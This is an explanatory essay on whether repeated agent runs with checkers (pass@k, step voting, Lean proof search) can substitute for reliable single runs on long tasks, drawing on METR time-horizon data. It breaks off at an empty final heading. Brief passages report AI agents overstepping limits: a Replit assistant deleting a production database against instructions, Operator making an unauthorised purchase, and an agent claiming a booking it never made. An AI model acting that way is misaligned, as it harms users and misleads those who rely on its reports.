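# Whether recoverable failures and repeated attempts can substitute for reliable capability on long tasks

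## Long tasks, attempts and the ways a run can fail

Large language models sample their output from a probability distribution, so a model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Developers increasingly use these models in agents, which are programs that let a model call tools, read the results and keep working, sometimes for hours, on a job such as fixing software or writing a proof. Agents tend to fail more often on longer jobs. A developer can try to make every run reliable, or can run the agent many times and keep a correct result. Whether repeated runs can substitute for reliability depends on the kind of failure, which varies greatly from task to task.

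### A task with hundreds of dependent steps

Formal mathematics is a clear example of a long task that a small mistake can spoil. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the user writes definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a program checks that every proof follows. Translating a research paper into Lean can take hundreds of definitions, lemmas and theorems that depend on one another. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system of cooperating agents to do this. They ran it on two recent papers about problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it proved 258 lemmas and theorems over three runs. In such work, changing one definition can break a proof far away in the file. If an agent leaves a hypothesis out of an intermediate lemma, everything it proves afterwards may be correct but useless for the intended theorem, which can waste hours of work. Some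 projects are far larger. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions a system called Gauss that wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the proofs on how densely spheres can pack in 8 and 24 dimensions.

Software has tasks of the same kind. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.) The old version had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files, and the new one had to behave the same way under a test suite with a million assertions.

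A long task differs from a collection of short ones because its parts depend on each other. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements of AI agents, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and work in parallel. They couldn't split up the debugging of a complex system this way, because each repair raises new problems that only make sense in light of the earlier ones.

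Suppose a task has 500 steps, every step must be right, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 61%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. If q is the accuracy per step, the agent completes t steps with probability q^t, and the longest task it can complete with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(q) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent complete a task about ten times as long.

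The formula that gives 0.7% assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues flag both assumptions as simplifications, and real runs can violate them. The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given success so far, may rise or fall during the run, and an agent that sees a proof break may repair it.

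### Attempts and checkers

An attempt, or run, is one complete try at a task from a fresh start. The task's success chance, p, is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) stress in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that p depends on the agent and the grading method as well as the task. For a given combination of the three, p is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly, and it stays the same even when repeated attempts have different outcomes.

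A checker, or verifier, accepts or rejects the result. It may be a proof checker, a test suite, a vote among several answers, another model acting as judge, or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the main kinds: code is fast, cheap and repeatable but tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form; models can handle open-ended work but vary from one call to the next; and human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. It also warns against checking what an agent says instead of the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

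A checker can accept a wrong result (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate f is the probability that the checker accepts a result given that it is wrong. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, the checker compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, and looks for the required facts in the agent's replies. An agent that breaks the shop's rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm can still pass, which is a false acceptance. As an example of a false rejection, Anthropic reports that on the benchmark's successor, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the checker marked it as a failure. Even Lean can let a wrong result through, because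 it will accept a valid proof of a theorem that the agent has stated wrongly.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and many authors call it coverage. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a single task with success chance p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

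pass^k = p^k

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, associated pass@k with finding solutions where they can be checked well, as code can with unit tests. They wanted pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer expects the right outcome on the first try.

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n attempts succeeded, putting c/n into the formulas gives biased estimates. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the estimate of pass@k is too low on average. The unbiased estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. With 3 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, there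 are 45 possible pairs. Of these, 24 contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 53%, and 3 contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 7%. Putting 0.3 into the formulas would have given 51% and 9%.

Pass@k assumes independent attempts and a perfect checker. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that each attempt must be an independent draw from the model's output, which excludes an attempt that starts from the notes of an earlier failure. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) defines coverage as performance when someone can always identify the correct answer, so pass@k is an upper limit on the performance a user gets when they must pick one of k answers.

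On the 500-step task, where each attempt has a 0.66% chance of success, 106 attempts give better than even odds of at least one success, and 455 give 95%. That many attempts may be practical. But if the checker accepts just 1% of wrong results, it will pass more wrong results than right ones, because wrong results are so much more common. Further attempts do not change that proportion, so an imperfect checker imposes a precision ceiling, the highest share of correct submissions that even unlimited attempts can reach.

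### Two agents with the same score

The formulas apply to one task at a time, but benchmarks report averages over many tasks. An average doesn't show how an agent's success rate varies from task to task, which determines whether retrying works. For example, a steady agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others scores 50%, as does an erratic agent that solves every task half the time, but retrying helps only the erratic agent.

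| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in 8 (pass@8) | 50% | 99.6% |
| Eight successes in 8 (pass^8) | 50% | 0.4% |

With a good checker and eight attempts, the erratic agent completes nearly every task. Without a checker, it has a 50% chance of success on each task, however many attempts it makes. The steady agent gains nothing from a second attempt, but it may be easier to use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that if an agent fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, people can do those tasks themselves and leave the rest to the agent.

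Real agents fall between the two, as an example from METR shows. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and set that rate at 50%. The time horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long an agent keeps running. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Succeeding every time does not mean the agent is fully reliable, because METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% chance on a task would pass all six about half the time. Retrying with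 a perfect checker would have raised this agent's success rate on such tasks from around half to around two thirds, far below the 99.6% in the table.

Applying the formula to an average success rate can therefore be badly misleading. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model, on 128 competition maths problems. Its average success rate was 27% per attempt. If every problem had been equally hard for it, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded on 96% of the problems. Calculating from the measured success rate on each problem lowers that figure to 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

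The gap between the two measures roughly indicates how steady an agent is. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), many models' scores drop two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3, whereas the erratic agent's would drop sevenfold and the steady agent's would not drop at all. A model's steadiness can also vary with the task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on one group of tasks than on another, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern.

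### Three questions about a failure

A success rate counts every failure alike. For someone deciding whether to try again, three things about a failure matter.

A failure is conservative if the agent gives no answer or admits that it has failed, rather than presenting a wrong answer as right. LeanMarathon allows for conservative failures, since an agent assigned a lemma must either prove it or report why nobody should try to prove it yet. In the Bun port, some failures were not conservative. In one case, the new code gave a library some memory to release later but then released it immediately, so the library would have released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, and it took a separate copy of Claude, told to assume that the code was wrong, to find the fault. If an agent admits failure, the user knows to try again without further checking, but if it presents a wrong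 answer as right, the user depends entirely on the checker to catch the error. Ordinary accuracy scores do not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

A systematic failure recurs across attempts at the same task, so retrying does not help. In the 500-step example, where the agent gets 99% of steps right, about one attempt in 150 succeeds if errors strike at random. If the agent instead always fails the same 1% of steps, a typical 500-step task contains about five of them, and no attempt at it succeeds. A systematic failure can produce different mistakes each time. Rabanser and colleagues describe a chatbot for businesses, launched by New York City in 2024, that gave ten journalists different answers to the same question, all of them incorrect. It takes repeated attempts to tell whether a failure is systematic, and even then the fault may lie outside the agent. Anthropic has found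 that, with its strongest models, a task with no success in a hundred attempts is most often a broken task.

Failed runs also differ in whether their effects can be undone. In the Lean project, the worst result of a bad edit should be a rejected patch, and the next attempt starts from the same files. But in July 2025, an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted an entire production database against explicit instructions. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a smaller case, in which a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought groceries for $31.43 without permission. Besides the harm they do, permanent effects undermine the formula for pass@k, because an attempt made after a database is deleted is not an attempt at the same task.

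A failure is recoverable if success remains possible after it, whether later in the same run, from a saved state or in a new attempt. Answering one of the three questions doesn't settle the other two. For example, an agent may do permanent damage and then honestly report that it has failed, and a wrong answer may be harmless if a test suite rejects it within seconds.

One view is that a model that usually fails can still do long tasks, because developers can repeat whole runs, or take votes on single steps, and use a checker to select the correct results. The opposing view is that each run must itself be reliable, because errors accumulate, recur, do lasting damage or are mistaken for success, and more attempts do not fix these problems.

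## The case for repeated attempts with checking

Engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Memory chips flip bits and communication channels lose them, but error-correcting codes add enough redundancy to recover the data, so programmers can write software as if the hardware never failed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) argue for treating language models the same way. A model that makes one error per thousand steps will almost certainly fail a task with a million dependent steps. They cut the task into the smallest possible steps and correct errors at each one, rather than waiting for a model with a low enough error rate.

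Meyerson and colleagues see this as a second way to scale AI, alongside building larger and more intelligent models. Cognizant (2025), whose AI lab did the research with the University of Texas at Austin, suggested that the trouble may lie in how developers structure a model's work rather than in how the model thinks. Meyerson and colleagues also expect safety benefits, because an agent that handles one small step has little room to do harm, people can audit it easily, and small models can do most of the work. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies the theory of error-correcting codes to groups of agents, describes their system as an independent discovery of a principle that the theory predicts. It adds that the resemblance is only structural, because the system votes among random samples while the theory assumes deterministic checks.

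### Voting on every step

In MAKER, a system by Meyerson and colleagues, each call to the model carries out one step. The prompt contains only the instructions, the current state and the previous move, so a long record of earlier steps can't interfere with the model's output. The model returns the next move and the resulting state.

MAKER then repeats the same call until one answer has k more votes than any other, and passes that answer to the next step. Two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly. MAKER also discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and makes the call again, a rule that Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. They found that badly formatted replies, which many developers would repair, often came from confused reasoning.

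Voting is the checker here, since nothing in the system knows the right answer. To see how well it works, suppose that a call gets a step right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. (This is the worst case, because wrong answers that differ from each other find it harder to build up a lead.) Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. Swapping every vote gives a sequence of the same length in which the wrong answer wins. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. The whole task succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote, which gives

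p_full = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

Here p_full is the probability of completing the task without an error, s is the number of steps in the task, and m is the number of steps in each call, which is 1 in MAKER. The chance that one call succeeds on one step is p, and k is a margin of votes, not a number of attempts.

For a task of 1,048,575 steps and a model that gets 99.9% of steps right, the formula gives:

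| Winning margin (k) | Odds of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 to 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | about a million to 1 | 35% |
| 3 | about a billion to 1 | 99.9% |

With a margin of k = 1, the first answer always wins, so there is no error correction. The formula reduces to p^s, the same compounding that caused the 500-step task to fail. Two more votes per step raise the chance of success from near zero to near certainty. Weaker models need a larger margin. At 90% accuracy per step, k = 8 gives a 98% chance of completing the task and takes about ten calls per step. At 60% accuracy, a 95% chance requires k = 42 and about 210 calls per step.

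The total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. At 99.9% accuracy, each additional vote in the margin makes an error on a given step about a thousand times less likely, so a task that is a thousand times as long needs a margin only one vote larger. The margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Since the system has to vote on every step, the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s.

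Voting only works if each call does very little. Suppose that each call carries out m steps, each with accuracy p, and the system votes on the whole reply. A reply is entirely right with probability p^m. As m grows, most replies contain their own mixture of errors and match no other reply, so the system can't use them. It needs 1/p^(m−1) replies for each usable vote, meaning a vote for the right answer or its main rival, and this number grows exponentially with m. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that is about 2.7 replies when each call does 1,000 steps, and about 22,000 when each call does 10,000. Voting on complete solutions to a million-step task would take too many replies to be feasible.

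### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, when researchers asked leading models to write out the whole solution, success rates fell to zero soon after five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require at least 1,048,575 moves.

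They first estimated several models' error rates on a random sample of steps and calculated what the full task would cost with each. The cheapest commercial choice was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per step but would have cost far more. They also ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and it got no step wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were mostly random. They set k to 3 and discarded replies longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

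MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly every step needed only three or four votes, and after the third round the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. This was one run of one puzzle, but it included more than a million separate votes, so it is good evidence that voting works on steps like these.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In the incorrect replies that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these replies then listed disk 13 at one end of the stack and others listed it at the other end, so the wrong votes split between two answers. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples.

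The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, but step 10,241 was clearly harder than most. Red-flagging seems to have helped with such steps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But the red-flagging rules reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the steps where voting is most likely to fail.

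### Where step voting breaks down

The model had very little to work out in the Hanoi run. Every prompt contained a complete strategy that determined the next move, and the puzzle defined what a step was. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they claim to have tested only execution.

In a further preliminary experiment, the model had to find the steps itself. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to a fixed depth, then solved the pieces and combined the results, again with votes. With a large enough k, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but multiplication has well-known decompositions, and it is unclear how an agent would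 find good ones for a research problem or a large piece of software.

Asking smaller questions provides some of the benefit even without voting. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested a very small model, with half a billion parameters. When the surrounding program supplied the operation and its target and asked the model for the rest, the model's score on one type of task rose from 5% to 91%. Before that, most of its outputs had contained no readable operation. The program was doing part of the task, though, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the model.

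Step voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one at every step, and a larger budget doesn't remove this requirement. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule for sampling one model repeatedly, which is that accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right as the number of votes grows. On a chain of dependent steps, a single step where the most common answer is wrong ruins the task. If the model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, more voting lowers accuracy on that step. The right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with k = 3 and only 2% of the time with k = 10.

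Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces on a line must swap places by sliding and jumping. With n = 12 this takes 168 moves, thousands of times fewer than the Hanoi run. They again supplied the strategy, used one call per step and required a winning margin of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini completed the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 11, up from 14% without voting, but in only 16% of runs with n = 12. It made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate did not exceed 8% on any step.

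On the hard steps, when a red piece joined a long row of red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out, so the board it returned was too short. A parser that counted pieces would have rejected these boards, just as MAKER's parser for the Hanoi run rejected any state that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without red-flagging, so their result is stronger evidence against voting alone than against MAKER as a whole. But red-flagging would not help with the many wrong answers that have no such visible flaw.

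Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context. It first samples several single-step answers and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model continue for eight steps, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and uses these longer replies to vote on the disputed step. A model that gets a step wrong in isolation often gets it right in the middle of a sequence. With LEAD, o4-mini completed 56% of runs with n = 12 and 76% with n = 13, using four to five times as many tokens as step voting. LEAD still detects a hard step only when the first answers disagree. With n = 17, GPT-5.2 so often gave the same wrong answer every time that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the first round from 17 votes to 70.

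The hard steps differed considerably from model to model, so a vote among different models might get past some of them. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how correlated errors are between different families of open models. It calculates that, at those correlations, a vote among agents with 80% accuracy would leave between 21% and 90% of the original errors, even with an unlimited number of voters.

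### Searching over whole proofs

A program that can recognise a correct answer can select it even if it isn't the most common one. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, voting on the answers would miss the one success, but a proof checker can find it. Developers can therefore repeat whole attempts without first dividing the task into steps. Formal mathematics suits this approach better than almost any other field, because the proof checker Lean can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before.

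In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used this to test AI on open problems. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. One, from 1931, concerns how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if no two of its subsets have the same sum. An agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A program called Comparator accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the given statement and used no extra assumptions.

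Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to know how often AI models succeed at open problems, because people who announce AI solutions rarely report how many attempts failed. They gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. On these problems and at this budget, whether any conjectures were solved depended on the choice of model, although better models are not the only way to complete long tasks.

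At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom consider this modest for an important open problem, and it supports the view that an agent can be useful even if it nearly always fails. The checker makes the agent useful, because without it mathematicians would have had to read 66 failed attempts to find two good proofs.

The 3% is a rate across problems, however, and not the chance that another attempt will solve a given problem. If every attempt at every conjecture had a 3% chance, someone could pick any one of them, spend about $10,000 on 33 attempts, and have a 63% chance of solving it. Adamczewski and Bloom made many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets and different settings, and the results look nothing like this:

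| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | no solutions |

If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, the chance of six successes in six attempts would be less than one in a billion. GPT-6 Astra could solve two of the conjectures reliably and three more sometimes, but made no progress on most of the rest. Three or so failures don't prove that an agent can't solve a particular problem, since an agent with a one-in-three chance per attempt fails three times in a row about 30% of the time. But if GPT-6 Astra had had that chance on all 56 of the other conjectures, the 172 attempts would have produced around 57 solutions.

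Additional attempts solved fewer conjectures per dollar. The original run solved two conjectures for roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together solved five for over $220,000. Each solution therefore cost about $10,000 in the original run and about $67,000 after it. The comparison is only rough, because Adamczewski and Bloom changed the budgets and settings as they went and did not attempt every conjecture equally often.

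The costs in the table also suggest that a larger budget helped, as well as repetition. Every solution to the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so an agent that stopped each attempt at the original limit would have solved none of them in these experiments. Even with the larger budget, two of the three attempts failed on #548 and #571.

### Longer attempts or more of them

A fixed budget can go to a few long attempts or many short ones. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Its agent, also called h1, is a simple loop around a model. The model edits a Lean file and sees any errors after each edit. When it submits a proof, a separate program checks it. If the program rejects the proof, the model summarises what it has learned and starts again from the current file with a fresh context. This continues until the program accepts a proof or the money runs out.

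One attempt by h1 can therefore contain hundreds of failures. The longest successful attempts went through up to 1,123 of these summaries or lasted up to 95 hours. A long attempt is itself a series of tries with a checker, but each try can build on the previous ones, which a new attempt cannot do.

Moalla and colleagues compared single long attempts with repeated attempts on five open Erdős problems, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Single long attempts reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138 per problem, including failures. Groups of up to three attempts, stopping at the first success, cost $202 to reach at least the same rate. At larger budgets, repeated attempts had higher success rates than single ones. Moalla and colleagues conclude that the best balance depends on the budget and the problem, and is hard to set in advance.

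The comparison covers only problems that h1 and two versions of an earlier system, AlphaProof Nexus, had each solved at least once. It shows how to spend money on problems the agent can solve, but nobody knows in advance whether a new problem is one of them. In a broader search, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of 236 targets listed as open in a public collection of formal conjectures. That is again about 3%, though the problems were different and probably easier.

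Longer attempts help only if the model keeps working. On six Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues compared one-line instructions with detailed ones that, among other things, told the model not to give up just because a problem was open. With the same limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with the detailed instructions did better than six with the short ones. How often the model summarised its work also mattered. On 100 university competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when it had to stop and summarise after every turn, 72 after every ten turns, and 60 after every 200. Restarting too often discarded useful work, while very long contexts seem to have made the model less productive.

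Fresh attempts were most useful for solving the few problems left after the first attempt. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 competition problems in single attempts and the other two with extra attempts. With Anthropic's Opus 4.7, it solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition at the first attempt and the remaining one within six. Repetition did not help on a sixth open problem, Erdős 125. All sixteen of h1's attempts ended in Lean timeouts, although the full version of AlphaProof Nexus, which combines the same language model with a specialised prover, had solved it.

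## The case that each run must be reliable

Votes and repeated attempts work around an agent's mistakes but don't make them rarer. The opposing view is that long tasks need an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Its supporters can cite the arithmetic of long tasks, how people learn from failure, and what users need from an agent in practice.

### The half-life of an agent

METR's time horizons show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of the decline. It assumes that the hazard rate is constant, so an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. (A minute here is a minute of a skilled human's time.) Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon, T50. The chance that it completes a task of length t is

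S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The calculation is the same as for the 500-step task, but with minutes instead of steps.

To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability s, set S(t) equal to s and solve for t:

t = T50 × ln(s)/ln(0.5)

For s = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, three stretches with an 80% chance of success each give 0.8^3, or 51%. For s = 0.99 the multiplier is 0.0145, or about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. To succeed 99.9% of the time, it would be limited to tasks that take a person 52 seconds or less.

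If the model is right, a long 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether an AI can do long tasks dependably. METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. Faster doubling would shorten the delay proportionally. Some industries demand far more than 99% reliability. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

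Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But his curve predicted somewhat longer 80% horizons than METR measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the 80% horizon at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon across models.

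### When the hazard rate falls

Ord has since given up the constant hazard rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds one number, k, to the model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so the longer an agent has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the formula's results for each value of k, assuming the same 50% horizon.

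| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, and better on long ones. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks from a seventieth of the 50% horizon to less than a thousandth. The agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. This strengthens the worry about dependable work, but the lower k also makes repeated attempts more effective on long tasks. On a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard rate would need 178 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success, while one with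 k at 0.6 would need eight.

A falling hazard rate may result from averaging across tasks rather than from agents recovering from their mistakes. METR's data compare tasks of different lengths, and some tasks may be harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate on each. Its average success rate is 50% on 2.6-hour tasks. A single constant-hazard curve through that point predicts 12% on eight-hour tasks, but the true average is 29%. The average hazard rate falls, although it is constant within each run, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

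The shape of the curve matters most at high success rates, where there is the least evidence. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, using the logarithm of task length. According to Ord, Hamilton found that this curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two agree closely on tasks that an agent completes about half the time, but diverge as tasks get shorter. With k at 0.6, reducing the Weibull curve's failure rate tenfold requires a task about 46 times shorter, compared with about 16 times shorter for a curve of METR's type with the same slope at the 50% point. The gap widens with each further cut in the failure rate.

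When both curves are fitted to METR's data, the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's. At the task length where METR's curve predicts one failure in 100 tasks, the Weibull curve predicts about six. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. Estimates of the 99% horizon that come from extending a curve are too uncertain to rely on.

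Neither version of Ord's model favours either side of the wider argument. Under a constant hazard rate, a task ten half-lives long succeeds once in 1,024 runs, so repeating the whole task seems impractical. But if failures are random and a checker can confirm each tenth of the work before the agent continues, each tenth takes two tries on average, for a total of 20. The curve gives the chance that a run fails, but not whether the next run would fail in the same way or whether anyone could detect the failure.

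### Searching and learning

People usually get better at a task by failing at it. A programmer may need several tries to get an unfamiliar tool working, then use it without trouble for the rest of the project. But a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. A fresh attempt starts with the same weights and instructions as the previous one, so it has the same chance of success. According to this argument, repeated attempts can only find solutions the model could already produce.

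Suppose a model and a person each have a 10% chance of success on the first attempt, and the person's chance rises by ten percentage points after each failure. The model has a 41% chance of succeeding within five attempts, and the person has an 85% chance. The person also brings what they learned to the next task of the same kind, while the model starts again at 10%. If both had started at zero, only the person could ever succeed.

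AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, illustrates the difference between search and learning. It uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. Training took the network from random play to a superhuman level, and no practical amount of search with the untrained network would have reached that level. But AlphaZero also learned from the results of its searches, and a language model's successful attempts can likewise become training data for a later model, so search and learning are not strict alternatives. Someone who needs a long task done this week still has to use the current model as it is.

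However, a model's output depends on its context as well as its weights, so an agent can write down what went wrong and read the notes before it tries again. Moalla and colleagues' h1 agent did this with summaries. At smaller budgets, its single long attempts did better than repeated fresh ones, which is some evidence that the summaries preserved useful lessons. But h1 could learn from Lean's exact error messages, and few other kinds of work provide such precise feedback.

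Notes can preserve mistakes as well as lessons. Rabanser and colleagues warn that small inaccuracies in an agent's working memory may compound and change what it does later. They cite the early example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 kept repeating false claims after users corrected it and began giving hostile replies in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. A model can also become more likely to make errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, an effect known as self-conditioning.

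METR's data weakly support the argument from learning. On tasks that took about an hour and a half, people succeeded about half the time. If their hazard rate had been constant, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting parts of a task that had gone wrong. He also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different abilities, which would flatten it even if nobody learned anything.

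Newer models have not clearly moved towards the human pattern. Ord reports that k has changed little over the years, and that models have improved by having a lower hazard rate at every point in a task. He expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was only average, a wide gap like the one seen in people. But Hamilton's estimate of its k was close to those for other agents. Ord finds this puzzling and suspects the estimate is noisy, because there is little data on any single model.

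### What an accuracy score leaves out

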